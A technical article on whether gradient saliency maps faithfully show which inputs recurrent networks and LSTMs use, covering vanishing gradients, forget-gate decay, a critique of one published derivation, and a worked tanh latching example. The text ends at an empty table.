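# Gradient saliency in recurrent networks: whether it shows what the network uses, and how sequence position biases it

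## Recurrent networks, gradient saliency and what faithfulness means

Gradient saliency is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It scores each input by the size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to that input. A high score means that a slight change to the input would change the output a lot. Researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map, over the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the time steps of a brain scan.

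A recurrent network is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a state forward from each step to the next. The scores in its saliency maps often shrink towards the beginning of the sequence, an effect called vanishing saliency. These low scores may be correct because the network ignores its early inputs, or they may be misleading because the network uses those inputs but the derivative doesn't reflect this. Telling these cases apart requires a precise account of the network, the scores, and what it means for a network to "use" an input.

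### How a recurrent network reaches a prediction

Take a sentence of $T$ words. The network first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers fixed during training, so that the input becomes a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The simplest of the recurrent networks that Li, Chen and colleagues examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) then applies the same update at every step:

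$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V x_t)$$

The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. After the last word, the network uses only the final hidden state to compute a score for each class $c$ (positive or negative, for example), $S_c = w_c^\top h_T + b_c$. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Any effect the first word has on the prediction must therefore pass through every later update of $h$.

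The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates that control it. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the update as follows, where $\sigma$ is a function that squashes numbers into the range from 0 to 1 and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

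$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_{xi}x_t + W_{hi}h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_{xf}x_t + W_{hf}h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_{xo}x_t + W_{ho}h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_{x\tilde c}x_t + W_{h\tilde c}h_{t-1} + b_{\tilde c})\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The fifth line updates the cell state, which serves as the network's memory. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde c_t$ is added. When the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the cell state passes through the step unchanged. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state.

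A BiLSTM runs two LSTMs over the sequence in opposite directions and joins their outputs. The backward LSTM processes the first word of the sentence last, so a word early in the sentence is not early for both LSTMs. Other designs use pooling, which combines the hidden states of all steps by mean, maximum or a learned weighting (attention) before the prediction.

### From derivatives to scores

The method came from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, where the size of each weight gives the importance of the corresponding pixel in the image $I$. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights equal to the derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial I$ at $I_0$. One backward pass computes all of these derivatives.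 Each pixel's score was the absolute value of its derivative or, for colour images, the largest absolute value across its channels. Simonyan et al. credited Baehrens et al. (2010) with a similar technique.

Researchers applied gradient saliency to text within a year, first in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) and then in a later version of the work, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas's *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014). They used saliency to pick out the telling sentences in film reviews, but their network was convolutional and carried no state from step to step. Li and colleagues brought the method to recurrent networks in 2015. They applied it to a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a BiLSTM, all of which classified the sentiment of phrases and sentences from film reviews.

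The derivative for a grey pixel is a single number, but a word's embedding may have 60 entries, so the derivative for one word is a vector $g_t = \partial S_c/\partial x_t$ of 60 numbers, which researchers have to reduce to one. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes how they do this: some add up the absolute values (the L1 norm), some take the vector's length (the L2 norm), some take the mean, and some take the dot product with the embedding. These methods can give very different results. For a derivative of (3, −3), the L1 norm is 6 and the L2 norm is about 4.2, while the mean is 0. The dot product depends on the word, and is 0 if the embedding is (1, 1) but 6 if it is (1, −1).

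That dot product is gradient×input. Denil and colleagues derived it by differentiating with respect to the choice of word from the dictionary, which by the chain rule gives $g_t \cdot x_t$. Two other methods compare the input with a neutral one. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline $b$ to the input $x$. Occlusion replaces one input with a neutral value and records the change in the output. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

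| Method | Score of the word at step $t$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | $\lVert g_t \rVert_1$ or $\lVert g_t \rVert_2$ | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient×input | $g_t \cdot x_t$ | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | $(x_t - b_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_t}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$ | some 20 to 300 gradient computations |
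| Occlusion | $S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } x_t = 0)$ | one extra forward pass per word |

These methods can disagree badly. Bastings and colleagues show a sentence where the token "eastwood" scores highest under the L2 norm of the gradient, lowest under gradient×input and in the middle under integrated gradients. All three methods were applied to the same model, BERT, which is a transformer and not a recurrent network.

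### Sensitivity, contribution and use

Much of the disagreement between the methods arises because they measure different things. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of two investments that grow into a capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first would have contributed 105,000 dollars and the second 10,000, which reverses the order. Gradient saliency measures sensitivity, the effect of a tiny change in an input. Someone who asks why the network made a prediction usually wants the contribution, the effect of the input's actual value.

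In a linear model, gradient×input closes the gap. In a network with flat regions it may not. Sundararajan and colleagues take the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, and so is gradient×input, although the input has moved the output all the way from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients recovers the full contribution: the slope averages ½ along the path from 0 to 2, and ½ times 2 is 1. Occlusion gives 1 as well. (The flat part is an instance of saturation, which recurrent networks have in abundance.)

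Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline. Integrated gradients needs a reference and a path, occlusion needs a neutral value, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs fixed rules for sharing out the output score as it is passed backwards. For words, the neutral value is usually a vector of zeros, which is not a word, so a network may react to it in ways that have little to do with the word it replaced. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, suspect this is why occlusion gave unreliable scores in small LSTMs trained to subtract one number from another. The networks had always seen two relevant numbers in training, and occlusion blanked one out.

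It seems best, then, to define use by replacement with something the network could really have met. A network uses an input if replacing that input with a plausible alternative changes its output:

$$S_c(x) \neq S_c(x \text{ with } x_t \text{ replaced by } x'_t) \quad \text{for some plausible } x'_t$$

For "hate" in a film review, the alternative might be "love" or "watched". The size of the change in the output measures how much the network uses the word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, address the same difficulty by training their model on inputs with masked words, so that it has already been trained on such inputs when words are removed to test it. The definition can miss redundant inputs. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", replacing either one may change nothing, while replacing both changes the verdict. Inputs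 that carry the same information therefore have to be replaced together.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A good explanation of a model should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model uses to reach its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who work with this system will do better because they can tell from the highlights when to trust the answer, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached it. Human approval therefore cannot serve as a test of faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether the explanation fits the model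 would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

If a network ignores the opening of a review, its saliency map should fade to blank there, even though this looks wrong to a reader who can see that the opening gives the reviewer's verdict. Early work on images could also confuse what matters to a person with what the network uses. Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in a competition for locating objects in photographs, which tests whether the high scores fall on the object, but a classifier may well rely on the background.

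There is less agreement on how to measure faithfulness. Two common tests use the words that an explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency keeps only those words and checks whether the prediction holds, while comprehensiveness deletes them and checks whether it falls. A third test, infidelity, checks how well the scores predict the change in output when the input changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. In the review with two damning words, for example, an explanation that ranks "awful" highest passes the sufficiency test because that word alone keeps the verdict negative, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because deleting "awful" leaves "terrible" in place. Shanklin and co-authors conclude that the purpose of the explanation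 should justify the choice of test.

The purpose here is to learn which inputs the network used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a suitable measure, the correlation between importance scores and the effects of actually intervening. The review applies this measure to components inside a model, but it can also be applied to inputs. An explanation is then faithful to the degree that it ranks inputs by how much the network uses them. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg also argue, because any summary of a complicated network will be wrong somewhere.

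### Two position biases and four cases

Both a network and an explanation of it can have a position bias. A network has one if it relies more on inputs at some positions than at others. An explanation has one if it gives different scores to inputs that the network uses equally, because of their positions. Either bias, or both together, could produce a saliency map that fades along the sequence.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, found a way to expose the second kind. They trained transformers on sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels, so that no position held any information about the answer, and recorded which position each method ranked first. In one such model, plain gradient saliency strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while integrated gradients spread its choices far more evenly. The models might still have had leanings of their own.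 But both methods explained the same models, so a difference between the methods cannot come from the models alone. (The bias ran towards the beginning, the reverse of the fading in recurrent networks, so nothing about its direction carries over.)

For one early input there are four possible cases:

| | Saliency high | Saliency low |
|---|---|---|
| **Network uses the early input** | correct | miss: the explanation is at fault |
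| **Network does not use the early input** | false alarm: the explanation is at fault | correct: the network ignores the input |

The false alarm can happen because words are separate points and the derivative measures how the output would change in the space between them. Suppose an input can only be 0 or 1 and the network computes $x(1-x)$. The output is 0 either way, so the network does not use the input, yet the derivative is 1 at $x=0$ and −1 at $x=1$.

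Vanishing saliency concerns the right-hand column, and the map alone doesn't show which row applies. For example, suppose one network outputs 1 whatever its first input is, while another applies the flat-topped function of Sundararajan and colleagues to its first input. When that input is 2, both networks output 1 and both have a derivative of exactly 0. When it is 0, the first network still outputs 1 but the second outputs 0. The derivative at 2 can't distinguish the networks, however carefully it is computed, because they are the same function around that point. A gradient that is tiny instead of zero leaves the same doubt about whether the network uses the input.

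Both cases occur in trained networks. Li and colleagues gave their simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The saliency map put all its weight on the second clause and none on the first. Yet the network classified the sentence as very negative, and it confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive. The first clause therefore determined the negative classification, and the saliency map missed it. Deleting a clause is a rougher test than swapping a word, but it is fair here because the training data included thousands of sentence fragments.

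Ismail and colleagues trained LSTMs to tell apart two classes of artificial time series, 100 steps long, that differed only in one block of steps. With the block in the first 30 steps, the LSTM reached 53.4% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. With the block in the middle, it reached 98.6%, which it could only do by using something in the block. The overlap between the saliency map and the block was 0.000 both times. This overlap measure is harsh, giving only 0.019 even for a block at the very end that the LSTM classified perfectly, so the zeros do not prove that the maps were blank. Still, the score was the same for a network that had barely learned to use the block and one that depended on it. Sundararajan and colleagues had met the general problem two years earlier. None of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished a faulty model from a faulty explanation, or either of these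 from the side effects of altering the data.

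## How the gradient shrinks with distance from the output

Vanishing saliency follows from the chain rule. Since the word at step $t$ reaches the score of a simple recurrent network only through every later update of the hidden state, the gradient multiplies the derivatives along the way:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h_T}\; J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

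Each $J_i$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every entry of the new hidden state with respect to every entry of the old one. The output derivative $\partial S_c/\partial h_T$ is the same for every word in the sentence. The local derivative $\partial h_t/\partial x_t$ depends on the word and on the state at that step. Only the number of Jacobians depends on the word's distance from the output. The gradient for the last word contains none, and the gradient for the first word contains $T-1$.

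For the simple network, $J_i = \mathrm{diag}(1-h_i^2)\,W$, because the slope of tanh is $1-\tanh^2$. With a single hidden unit, $J_i$ is a single number. If it equals 0.9 at every step, 50 steps multiply the gradient by 0.005, and if it equals 1.1, they multiply it by 117.

### When the product shrinks and when it grows

Researchers studied these Jacobians long before anyone drew saliency maps of recurrent networks, because training depends on them too. To adjust the weights, the training algorithm needs the derivative of the error with respect to earlier states, and that derivative contains the same product. In *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, Hochreiter (1998) wrote this product as a sum over all the paths a signal can take back through the network. In a network of $n$ units there are $n^{q-1}$ paths over $q$ steps, and each contributes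 a product of $q$ factors, one weight times one slope per step. If every factor is below 1 in size, each path's contribution shrinks exponentially with $q$.

The logistic function ($\sigma$ in the LSTM equations) has a slope of at most ¼, so each path fades if the weights are below 4. The number of paths grows with $q$, however, so the weights must be smaller to bound the sum over all paths. If no weight exceeds $w_{\max} < 4/n$, the whole derivative is at most $n\,(n w_{\max}/4)^q$. For ten units with weights of at most 0.2, this bound is about $9 \times 10^{-15}$ after 50 steps.

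Hochreiter pointed out that larger weights don't necessarily keep the gradient from shrinking, because they push the units into saturation. Take one logistic unit that feeds its output back to itself with a weight of 2 and has no other input. It settles at about 0.84, where the slope is 0.13, so each step multiplies the gradient by 0.26. With a weight of 20, it settles so close to 1 that the slope is only $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and the factor per step falls to $4 \times 10^{-8}$. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it scales distant and recent contributions equally. For the same reason, brightening a whole saliency map can't restore the balance between its early and late words.

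A more compact condition comes from Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. Let $\gamma$ be the steepest slope of the squashing function, which is 1 for tanh and ¼ for the logistic function, and let $\sigma_{\max}$ be the largest singular value of $W$, the most by which $W$ can lengthen any vector. One Jacobian then lengthens a vector by at most $\gamma\sigma_{\max}$, and the gradient vanishes if

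$$\gamma\,\sigma_{\max} < 1$$

Pascanu and colleagues stated this condition for the largest eigenvalue of $W$, but their proof bounds the norm of a matrix, which requires the largest singular value. *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016) and *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) both give the condition with the singular value.

The gradient can grow even when the eigenvalue condition implies that it should vanish. The only eigenvalue of the matrix $W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$ is 0, but if the second unit is saturated, with a slope of 0, and the first has a slope of 1, each further step doubles the gradient.

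In a linear network with all eigenvalues below 1, the gradient can still rise with distance from the output before it falls. *Eigenvalue Normalized Recurrent Neural Networks for Short Term Memory* (Helfrich and Ye, 2019) discusses this effect under the name "transient amplification". With $W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$, the derivative of the first unit with respect to the second unit's value $k$ steps earlier is $k \cdot 0.9^{k-1}$, which is 1 after one step, 3.9 after ten, 0.29 after fifty and 0.003 after a hundred. If the input enters at the second unit and the output depends on the first, the saliency map peaks around ten steps before the end and fades for inputs earlier than that.

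The product can grow only if $\gamma\sigma_{\max}$ is above 1, and even then it may not, because the actual slopes are often well below the steepest one. If it did grow, the saliency scores would be highest at the beginning of the sequence instead.

We should also expect the gradient to shrink in networks that remember well. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) considered networks that store information in a stable state, so that noise in later inputs can't erase it. Such a network has to damp small disturbances, and they proved that the derivative of its later states with respect to its earlier ones then goes to zero as the number of steps between them grows.

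El Hihi and Bengio (1995), in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, attributed the difficulty to the number of Jacobians multiplied together and proposed adding paths with fewer steps, through units that change slowly. Pooling and BiLSTMs also shorten the path. With mean pooling, every hidden state feeds the output directly, so the gradient for each word includes a term with no Jacobians. In a BiLSTM that joins the final states of its two halves, the words in the middle are furthest from both outputs, so one would expect the scores to fade there.

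### The forget gates of an LSTM

In an LSTM, a change can travel through the hidden state or the cell state, so one step has four Jacobians. Writing $e_t = o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_t)$ for the factor that converts a change in the cell state into a change in the hidden state, they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} &= \mathrm{diag}(f_t) & \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} &= B_t\\
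\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} &= \mathrm{diag}(e_t \odot f_t) & \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} &= A_t + \mathrm{diag}(e_t)\,B_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrix $B_t$ describes how the previous hidden state affects the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate, and $A_t$ describes how it affects the output gate. Both contain learned weight matrices. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) sets up the calculation for the hidden and cell states jointly, and *h-detach* (2018), which modifies LSTM training, also tracks the derivatives of both.

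The simplest route from an early input to the output stays in the cell state until the last step and only then enters the hidden state. Along this direct path,

$$\left.\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t}\right|_{\text{direct}} = \mathrm{diag}\big(e_T \odot f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{t+1}\big)$$

Apart from the factor $e_T$, the decay is the product of the forget gates. Over 50 steps, gates of 0.9 leave about 0.005 of the gradient, while gates of 0.99 leave about 0.61. Each entry of the cell state has its own forget gate, so a few entries with long memories can dominate the gradient of early inputs. If 99 entries have gates of 0.9 and one has a gate of 0.99, then after 50 steps that one contributes more than the other 99 combined, provided all 100 contributed equally before the decay.

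*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) describes the same decay as a forgetting time, the number of steps after which a stored value has fallen to 37% of its size. For a constant gate $f$, this is $-1/\ln f$, or 9.5 steps at 0.9 and 99.5 steps at 0.99. On real text, where the gates vary, the paper estimates the time from a unit's average gate value. This estimate can be misleading because the decay depends on the product of the gate values. A gate that is 1 at 49 steps and 0 at one step averages 0.98, which suggests a forgetting time of about 50 steps. But the product is 0, so nothing from before the closed gate survives on this path.

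The remaining routes leave the cell state, pass through the hidden state and alter later gates or candidate values. Depending on the trained weights, they can add to the direct path's contribution to the gradient or cancel part of it. Backpropagation, which researchers use to compute saliency maps, includes every route, so the product of forget gates gives only part of the gradient.

### A derivation that overstates the decay

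Ismail and colleagues, whose experiments with planted blocks of signal appeared in the previous section, also offered a theoretical explanation for the fading in LSTMs. They started from the product formula for the simple network, with one factor $\partial h_i/\partial h_{i-1}$ per step, and expanded each factor through the gates. The result has four terms that contain a weight matrix, one for each gate and one for the candidate, and a further term with the forget gate alone. They argued that the terms with weight matrices eventually vanish if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1, which leaves

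$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_t) \odot f_t$$

From this they concluded that the forget gate controls how much saliency remains, and that the contribution of early steps eventually disappears. The forget gates do control the direct path, but the rate in their formula is badly wrong.

The product of hidden-state derivatives is incomplete because the LSTM also passes on its cell state, separately from $h_{t-1}$. The term with the forget gate alone shows the problem, since it is the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $c_{t-1}$, not $h_{t-1}$. *Hyperpruning* (2025) derives the LSTM's Jacobians for a different purpose, and its derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$ has no such term.

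One could write the direct path as a chain of hidden states by working out how much $c_{t-1}$ must have changed for $h_{t-1}$ to change by a given amount. Each step then gains a factor of $1/e_{t-1}$ and becomes $e_t f_t / e_{t-1}$. When the steps are multiplied, every $e$ between the two ends cancels, and the $1/e_t$ left at the early end cancels against the $e_t$ in the local derivative, leaving the product of the forget gates and a single $e_T$, as before. The formula of Ismail and colleagues lacks the $1/e_{t-1}$, so it applies the output-gate and tanh factor at every step, although the direct path passes through it only once, at read-out.

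The difference is enormous. The table sets $e$ to 0.5 throughout and compares the two calculations over 50 steps:

| Forget gate at every step | Product of forget gates | Factor of 0.5 applied once | Factor of 0.5 applied at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.003 | $5 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.30 | $5 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ |

The last row is the clearest test. With every forget gate at 1, the cell state keeps all of a stored change, and half of that change reaches the final hidden state, but the approximation gives a value close to zero.

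Dropping the terms with weight matrices causes a separate error. Their repeated product shrinks, but the terms themselves are no smaller at early steps than at late ones. Suppose the factor for one step is 0.75, of which 0.30 comes from the weight terms and 0.45 from the rest. Over 50 steps, the full product is $0.75^{50}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-7}$. Dropping the weight terms at each step gives $0.45^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-18}$, which is too small by a factor of about a hundred billion.

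The paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers disagreed about this part. One told Ismail and colleagues that it was unclear which terms eventually vanish and why, and asked for a more thorough explanation. Another called the theoretical contributions technically sound, but wanted to see how the learned forget gates differed between the standard LSTM and the proposed one. Those gate values would have shown how fast the direct path decayed in the trained networks. The published supplement spells out the chain rule in more detail but gives the same eigenvalue condition as the reason the terms vanish. These objections don't affect the paper's saliency maps, which were computed from the networks' actual gradients and did fade.

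### When a faded score is correct

A gradient that shrinks with distance may be an accurate description of the network. The simplest case is a linear recurrence with a single number as its state, $h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + w\,x_t$. Starting from zero and writing out all the steps gives

$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a^{T-t}\, w\, x_t, \qquad \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} = a^{T-t}\, w$$

Replacing $x_t$ with $x'_t$ changes the output by exactly $a^{T-t} w\,(x'_t - x_t)$, the derivative times the change in the input, however large that change is. With $a = 0.9$, an input 50 steps before the end has 0.5% of the effect of an equal input at the last step, and its gradient is also 0.5% as large. The saliency map fades for earlier inputs because the network relies on them less, so the position bias belongs to the network and the explanation is faithful.

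This holds for inputs that vary by similar amounts, since gradient saliency still measures sensitivity and not contribution.

In a linear recurrent network, the gradient need not shrink with distance from the output. Helfrich and Ye discuss networks with orthogonal recurrent matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Without a squashing function, the output's gradient with respect to the first input is then as long as its gradient with respect to the last. The resulting saliency map is even across positions, and it is as correct for this network as a fading map is for a network whose gradient shrinks. These networks cannot discard information that is no longer needed, so Helfrich and Ye added a second state whose contents decay.

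State-space models, a modern family of sequence models, return to linear recurrence on a larger scale. In a common form, the state follows $h_n = f_n \odot h_{n-1} + u_n$, where $f_n$ sets how much of the previous state the model retains and $u_n$ is what it adds at step $n$, with no squashing function between one state and the next. *Naju* (2026) presents a model of this kind with retention $f = \sigma(a)$, which lies strictly between 0 and 1 for any finite $a$. A stored contribution therefore can't grow, and after $k$ steps at constant retention it has been multiplied by $f^k$. At $f = 0.999$, about 36.8% is left after 1,000 steps and 13.5% after 2,000. In the full model the retention changes from token to token, so the product of the individual values replaces $f^k$.

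This matches the direct path of the LSTM, for which *ITNet* (2026) gives the same rule that the gradient passes almost unchanged when the forget gate is near 1 and stops when it is near 0. But in an LSTM the gates also depend on the hidden state. Suppose instead that $f_n$ and $u_n$ depend only on the current token, as they can in a single state-space layer. Replacing the token at step $t$ changes the state at that step by some $\Delta_t$, and the difference at step $T$ is exactly $f_T \odot \cdots \odot f_{t+1} \odot \Delta_t$. The gradient can give a wrong estimate of $\Delta_t$, for example because the token's own retention is saturated, but it captures the fading after step $t$ exactly. This no longer holds with several layers, because a changed output from one layer can alter the retention in the next at every later step.

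Fading can be faithful in a network with squashing functions too. The condition $\gamma\sigma_{\max} < 1$ holds at every possible state, not just along the path the network took for one sentence, so it also limits the effect of large changes. For the simple tanh network,

$$|S_c(x) - S_c(x')| \le \lVert w_c \rVert\; \sigma_{\max}^{\,T-t}\; \lVert V \rVert\; \lVert x_t - x'_t \rVert$$

where $x'$ is the same sentence with a different word at step $t$. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is 0.9 and $w_c$ and $V$ have norm 1, swapping a word 50 steps from the end for one whose embedding is 10 units away can't change the score by more than about 0.05. Helfrich and Ye prove a bound of the same form on the derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier input, and infer from it that the dependence itself goes to zero. They are entitled to that inference because their bound, too, holds everywhere.

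The shrinking product also weakens the signal a network needs to learn to use its early inputs, so training can produce a network that ignores them. Hochreiter reported a task that required a network to recall the first symbol of a sequence at the end. A standard gradient method for recurrent networks succeeded in up to 78% of trials when the gap was 4 steps and in none when it was 10, even after five million training sequences. LSTMs learned the task in every trial with a gap of 100 steps, after about 5,000 sequences. A low saliency score for the first symbol would usually be correct for a network that failed at this task, but not for one that solved it.

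Hochreiter also linked the vanishing gradient to vanishing information. A stable network compresses its possible states into a smaller and smaller volume, which lowers their entropy, a measure of how widely they spread. But a small volume can still preserve a distinction. If the states form two clusters, one for reviews with a friendly opening and one for reviews with a hostile opening, each cluster can shrink almost to a point while the gap between them stays the same.

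Pascanu and colleagues interpret a vanishing derivative as a sign that the later state doesn't depend on the earlier one, because the network is converging to a state it would reach from anywhere in the neighbourhood. Whether the saliency map is then faithful depends on how large that neighbourhood is. When $\gamma\sigma_{\max}$ is below 1, the neighbourhood includes every alternative input. This isn't guaranteed for the single tanh neuron that Bengio and colleagues used to store one bit, because that neuron needs a recurrent weight above 1.

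## How a network can remember an input that has no gradient

A tanh neuron whose recurrent weight is above 1 has two states in which it can rest. Bengio and colleagues studied this neuron with one input per step:

$$h_t = \tanh(w\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

When the inputs are zero, the state stays constant only if $h = \tanh(wh)$. For a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the only solution is 0, so the state decays to 0 and the effect of any earlier input fades. When $w$ is above 1, there are two more solutions, one positive and one negative, and the state settles at the one that matches its current sign, so the sign stores one bit. Bengio and colleagues called this latching.

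Later inputs can erase the bit only if they are large. Below a certain threshold they never change the sign, however many of them arrive. The threshold rises with the weight, but a larger weight also pushes the resting state further into the flat part of tanh, where the slope is small. The figures below follow from the formula:

| Weight $w$ | Resting states | Size of later inputs tolerated | Gradient factor per step | Factor over 20 steps |
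|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | ±0.710 | 0.078 | 0.62 | $7\times10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | ±0.958 | 0.53 | 0.17 | $3\times10^{-16}$ |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 1.30 | 0.03 | $5\times10^{-31}$ |

The neuron with the sturdiest memory has the smallest gradient.

### Why reliable memory makes the gradient vanish

Bengio and colleagues proved that this trade-off extends beyond a single neuron to any network whose state follows $a_t = M(a_{t-1}) + u_t$, where $M$ is a differentiable map and $u_t$ is the input. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby states converge to, and its basin is the set of all states that converge to it. A network with two attractors can store a bit by keeping its state in one basin or the other.

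The network loses the bit if noise pushes the state across the border between basins. Where the Jacobian of $M$ has a norm above 1, some neighbouring states move apart at each step, so a small disturbance can grow until it carries the state into the wrong basin. Suppose instead that the norm is at most some $\lambda < 1$ everywhere within a distance $d$ of the undisturbed path, and that no input is larger than $(1-\lambda)d$. At each step the map shrinks the existing error to at most $\lambda d$ and the input adds at most $(1-\lambda)d$, so the error never exceeds $d$. A network that has to resist noise must keep its state in a region like this.

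In a region where the network's state update is contracting, every Jacobian in the product that carries the gradient back has a norm below 1, so the derivative of a late state with respect to an early one shrinks towards zero. The contraction that removes noise also removes the effect of any small change to the early input, because the network has no mechanism for distinguishing such a change from noise.

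The proof assumes that the network stores its bit with hyperbolic attractors, where every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has magnitude below 1. Bengio and colleagues extended the result to periodic attractors and to networks that jump quickly from one stable state to another, but left the case of chaotic attractors open. For networks with more than one unit, the condition should be on the Jacobian's norm rather than its eigenvalues, as in Pascanu and colleagues' condition.

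A more important assumption is that noise reaches the stored state at every step. An LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced three years later, can avoid this. If it sets the input gate to 0 and the forget gate to 1, noise never enters the cell and the direct path keeps its whole gradient. The cell can't repair an error that does get in, but it doesn't need to if the gate stays shut. So the theorem doesn't show that every LSTM with a good memory has a vanishing gradient. (An LSTM can still lose the gradient at the moment of writing, if its gates or its candidate value are saturated, as they are in some LSTMs built by hand.)

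In other networks only some of the units latch. The gradient then vanishes along the latched units but survives along the rest. Bengio and colleagues noted in their appendix that a finite change to the latched units could move the network into a different basin, and that the gradient does not reflect this possibility. They were writing about training, but a saliency map of such a network has the same limitation. It could show clearly nonzero values at early steps and still leave out the part of the input that the network had stored most firmly.

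In the paper's experiments, gradient descent had to tune the first few inputs to a single neuron so that the neuron would hold the right sign through noise, and success became very rare as the sequences grew longer. Many networks, like those that failed Hochreiter's recall task, may therefore never learn to latch over long gaps. But Bengio and colleagues also found that training on short sequences first quickly brought the weights into the right region. Once the neuron has a weight above 1 and a strong enough first input, it holds the bit for 500 steps as easily as for five. A network can therefore latch over much longer gaps than gradient descent could have trained it on directly.

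### A latch worked through

If the neuron with $w = 2$ starts at 0 and receives a first input of +1 followed by twenty zeros, its state runs through 0.762, 0.909, 0.949, 0.956 and 0.957 and settles at 0.9575. If the first input is −1 instead, the state takes the same values with a minus sign. Changing the first input from +1 to −1 therefore moves the final output by 1.915, almost the whole range of tanh, so the network uses the first input under the definition of use.

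The gradient of the final state with respect to the first input is

$$\frac{\partial h_{21}}{\partial x_1} = (1-h_1^2)\prod_{t=2}^{21} 2\,(1-h_t^2) = 0.420 \times 0.347 \times 0.200 \times 0.172 \times \cdots \approx 2.9\times10^{-16}$$

with the later factors settling at 0.166. The last input is a zero that carries no information, and its gradient is 0.083, nearly 300 trillion times larger. A saliency map of this network is bright at the end and blank at the beginning, the opposite of what the network uses.

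| Method | Score of the first input | Score of the last input |
|---|---|---|
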